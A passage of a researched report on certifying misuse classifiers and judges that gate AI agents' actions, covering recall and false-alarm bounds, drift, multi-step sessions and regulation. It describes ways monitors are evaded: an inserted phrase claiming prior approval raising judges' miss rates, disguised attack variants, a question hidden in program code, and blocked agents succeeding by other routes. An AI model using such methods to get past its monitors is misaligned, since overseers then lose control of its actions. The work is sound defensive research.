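The limit held in every row. The researchers also re-split the data 50 times for each of two limits. Of these 100 searches, 99 produced a certified prompt, and all 99 prompts stayed within their limit on test data. A procedure with 90% confidence may fail one time in ten, so this one is evidently more cautious than necessary.

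The last column is the problem for misuse classifiers, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be below 1% in every row. The judges did much better on a smaller set of direct attacks. One certified prompt blocked none of the 77 harmless inputs in that set, but by the rule of three its FPR could still be almost 4%. The certificate does not limit false alarms, and Jawad and colleagues leave controlling both types of error together to future work.

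The paper states that the guarantee assumes future inputs come from the same distribution as the certifying data, so a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate it. It also does not cover attackers who adapt. In a separate experiment, an attacker could send up to 100 disguised variants of each of 30 attacks, and an attack counted as missed if any variant got through. The CRISP prompt with the 10% limit missed at most 7% of the attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 80% after 40 variants. The result is encouraging, but 7% of 30 is two attacks, which is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 20%. The variants also came from a fixed bank used for every prompt, so the attacker never learned from a refusal.

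### A recall floor and an FPR ceiling

An operator can always obtain a certificate for one kind of error, because a classifier that flags everything misses no misuse and one that flags nothing raises no false alarms. But there may be no threshold that keeps both kinds of error within the limits the operator wants.

Suppose the operator of the example classifier wants a recall of at least 80% and an FPR of at most 0.1%. Keeping the FPR that low requires a threshold of at least 3.09, where recall is at most 46%, while reaching 80% recall requires a threshold of at most 2.16, where the FPR is at least 1.5%. The two ranges don't overlap, and more test data wouldn't change that. Meeting both requirements takes a d' of at least z(0.8) − z(0.001), or 3.93, and somewhat more in practice, because the certified figures are always worse than the measured ones.

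A certificate that reports only missed violations can make a classifier look excellent even if it blocks most harmless requests. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested 23 judges that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. When calibrated to miss at most 5% of violations, all 23 blocked everything. Sample size alone can explain this, because a conformal target of 5% needs at least 19 violations for calibration, and only half of the 35 available were used. With a target of 10%, the judge built on Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

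A certificate applies only to a specific threshold, classifier and prompt, so it lapses if the operator moves the threshold, retrains the classifier or rewords its prompt. According to Bista and colleagues, the operator should freeze the classifier, collect fresh harmless examples, score them, set the threshold and only then deploy. The automatic reweighting that Leong tried after drift alarms is no substitute for these steps, because it carries no guarantee.

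A certificate should state even small technical settings, such as the limit on the length of a monitor's reply. Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors returned no valid score in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens, because they reached the limit before giving an answer. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score would hide this failure. Jawad and colleagues counted unreadable replies as "allow" in their experiments.

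Frequent recalibration also raises the chance of issuing a false certificate. If the errors are independent, an operator who issues a new 95% certificate every month has up to a 46% chance of issuing at least one false certificate in a year. To keep that yearly chance to 5%, the operator needs about 11,000 harmless examples a month with none flagged, instead of 5,990.

### What a bounded attacker does to the guarantee

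Ray's theory covers attackers who can alter the text that the judge reads, up to a limit such as a number of inserted tokens, without changing the action itself. In a session of H steps, an operator who wants at most a share δ of sessions to go wrong can calibrate each step to miss at most δ/H of violations. For 50 steps and a δ of 5%, each step can miss at most 0.1%, and calibrating to that rate takes at least 999 examples of violations. Ray also shows that calibrating on whole sessions avoids the division by H.

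Let η be the most that the attacker can add to the chance of a miss at any step. The guarantee then weakens from δ to

δ + H × η.

If η is 1%, the bound in the example rises from 5% to 55%. At 2% it passes 100% and guarantees nothing. The operator can compensate by calibrating each step to δ/H − η, but only after proving that η is below δ/H. With a proven η of 0.04%, the target per step would drop from 0.1% to 0.06%, and false alarms would increase.

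Ray's experiment suggests that real judges are far from meeting this condition. He added a fixed 16-token phrase claiming prior approval to the text the judges read. At a threshold of 0.5, the phrase raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A single phrase can show that η is large, but an operator needs a mathematical proof about the judge to show that η is small, however many attacks have failed.

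A gate that blocks actions can also change what the agent does next, even without an attacker who adapts. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. One of his gates prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only when the gate was present. An agent whose first action is blocked may try something else, and recordings of unblocked agents contain no examples of this. A certificate calculated from such recordings therefore covers single decisions, but may not cover complete sessions with an active gate.

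### Certified distance and free text

Image recognition has proofs of the kind that Ray's theory calls for. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) certify that a detector will catch every successful attack within a set numerical distance of a correctly classified image, however the attacker found the altered image. Their proof uses the margin, the gap between the scores of the top two classes. If a network's outputs can change only so fast as the pixels change, an attacker who stays within a small distance can push an image just across the boundary between two classes but not far beyond it. The altered image must therefore have a small margin, so the detector rejects every image whose margin is below a limit calculated from that distance and the network's maximum rate of change.

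The drawback is that the detector raises false alarms. On small colour photographs, with a network built to have a known maximum rate of change, it caught all the attacks at every distance tested.

| Certified distance | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 95.0% |

For ordinary networks, no useful maximum rate of change is known, so the rate is estimated near each image. On a standard network for larger photographs, at a distance of 0.1, one version of the detector caught 99.7% of attacks, but the proof applied to only 63.8%. The detector also rejected 9.4% of harmless images.

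They expect the method to extend to any task with a suitable margin and a limit on how much the input can change. Free text has no obvious limit. The number of changed words is a poor measure of changed meaning, since inserting "not" can reverse what a sentence means and a translation can replace every word while preserving the meaning. A certificate could cover, say, up to five replaced words, which would give some protection against attacks that append a short string of odd characters. But the red-teamers who hid a question in the functions of a computer program rewrote everything, so a distance large enough to include their version would also include an enormous number of innocent programs. Distance could instead be measured in the model's internal activations, but attackers choose the words, and nothing guarantees that a rewording keeps the activations close.

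The proof also assumes that the classifier gets the original input right. If the classifier already passes a plainly worded dangerous request, there is no correct decision for the proof to protect.

### What laws and reporting standards ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, both from 2025, call for processes and documents but set no minimum recall or maximum FPR for misuse classifiers. The Act requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and review whether their mitigations are adequate. Companies that sign the Code commit to using mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure and to reporting on their models.

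Legally requiring a specific recall would mean little without a fixed collection of attacks, and a developer could meet the requirement by flagging more harmless requests. A duty to report the figures in a comparable form would avoid both problems. Ray proposes a minimum standard for systems that check agents' actions. Developers would state the policy and the trusted information the system relies on, and would give target rates of misses and false alarms instead of an AUROC. They would say whether the agent can tell when it has been blocked, and rerun the same tasks with the system on and off. For any certificate, they would also state the calibration population, the exchangeability assumption and the allowance for attackers. OpenAI's published recall for GPT-5.6's monitor would not meet this standard, because it comes without an FPR.

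### Do conditional certificates help?

*C-SafeGen* (2026), which develops certified bounds for the output of language models, argues that safeguards without formal guarantees are hard to quantify and to validate across different uses. A certificate at least makes a claim specific enough to test. If a developer certifies an FPR below 0.05% and a customer's logs show a flag rate of 0.3%, then the traffic differs from the stated population, misuse is far more common than expected, or the certificate was wrong.

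Certificates for the FPR are also fairly safe from attackers. Bista and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to corrupt the calibration examples or change the harmless traffic. These certificates need almost no labels, so an operator has little reason not to have one.

The case against certificates is that people will think they guarantee more than they do. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, argues that conformal guarantees describe only a very specific aspect of uncertainty and depend on an assumption of exchangeability, which it considers quite unrealistic. The guarantees also hold on average over all inputs, so they can hide errors concentrated in one group. If virologists send 0.05% of harmless exchanges and the classifier flags all of those and no other harmless ones, it meets a budget of 0.05% exactly but is useless to virologists. Separate certificates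 for each group would reveal this, but each group would need its own 5,990 examples.

The objection is stronger for recall because attackers adapt, and a new jailbreak can make a valid certificate irrelevant. Certified recall is still useful for comparing two classifiers on the same attacks, or for checking that an update has not made detection worse. A developer who publishes it should give the name of the attack collection and the date of its newest attack next to the number.
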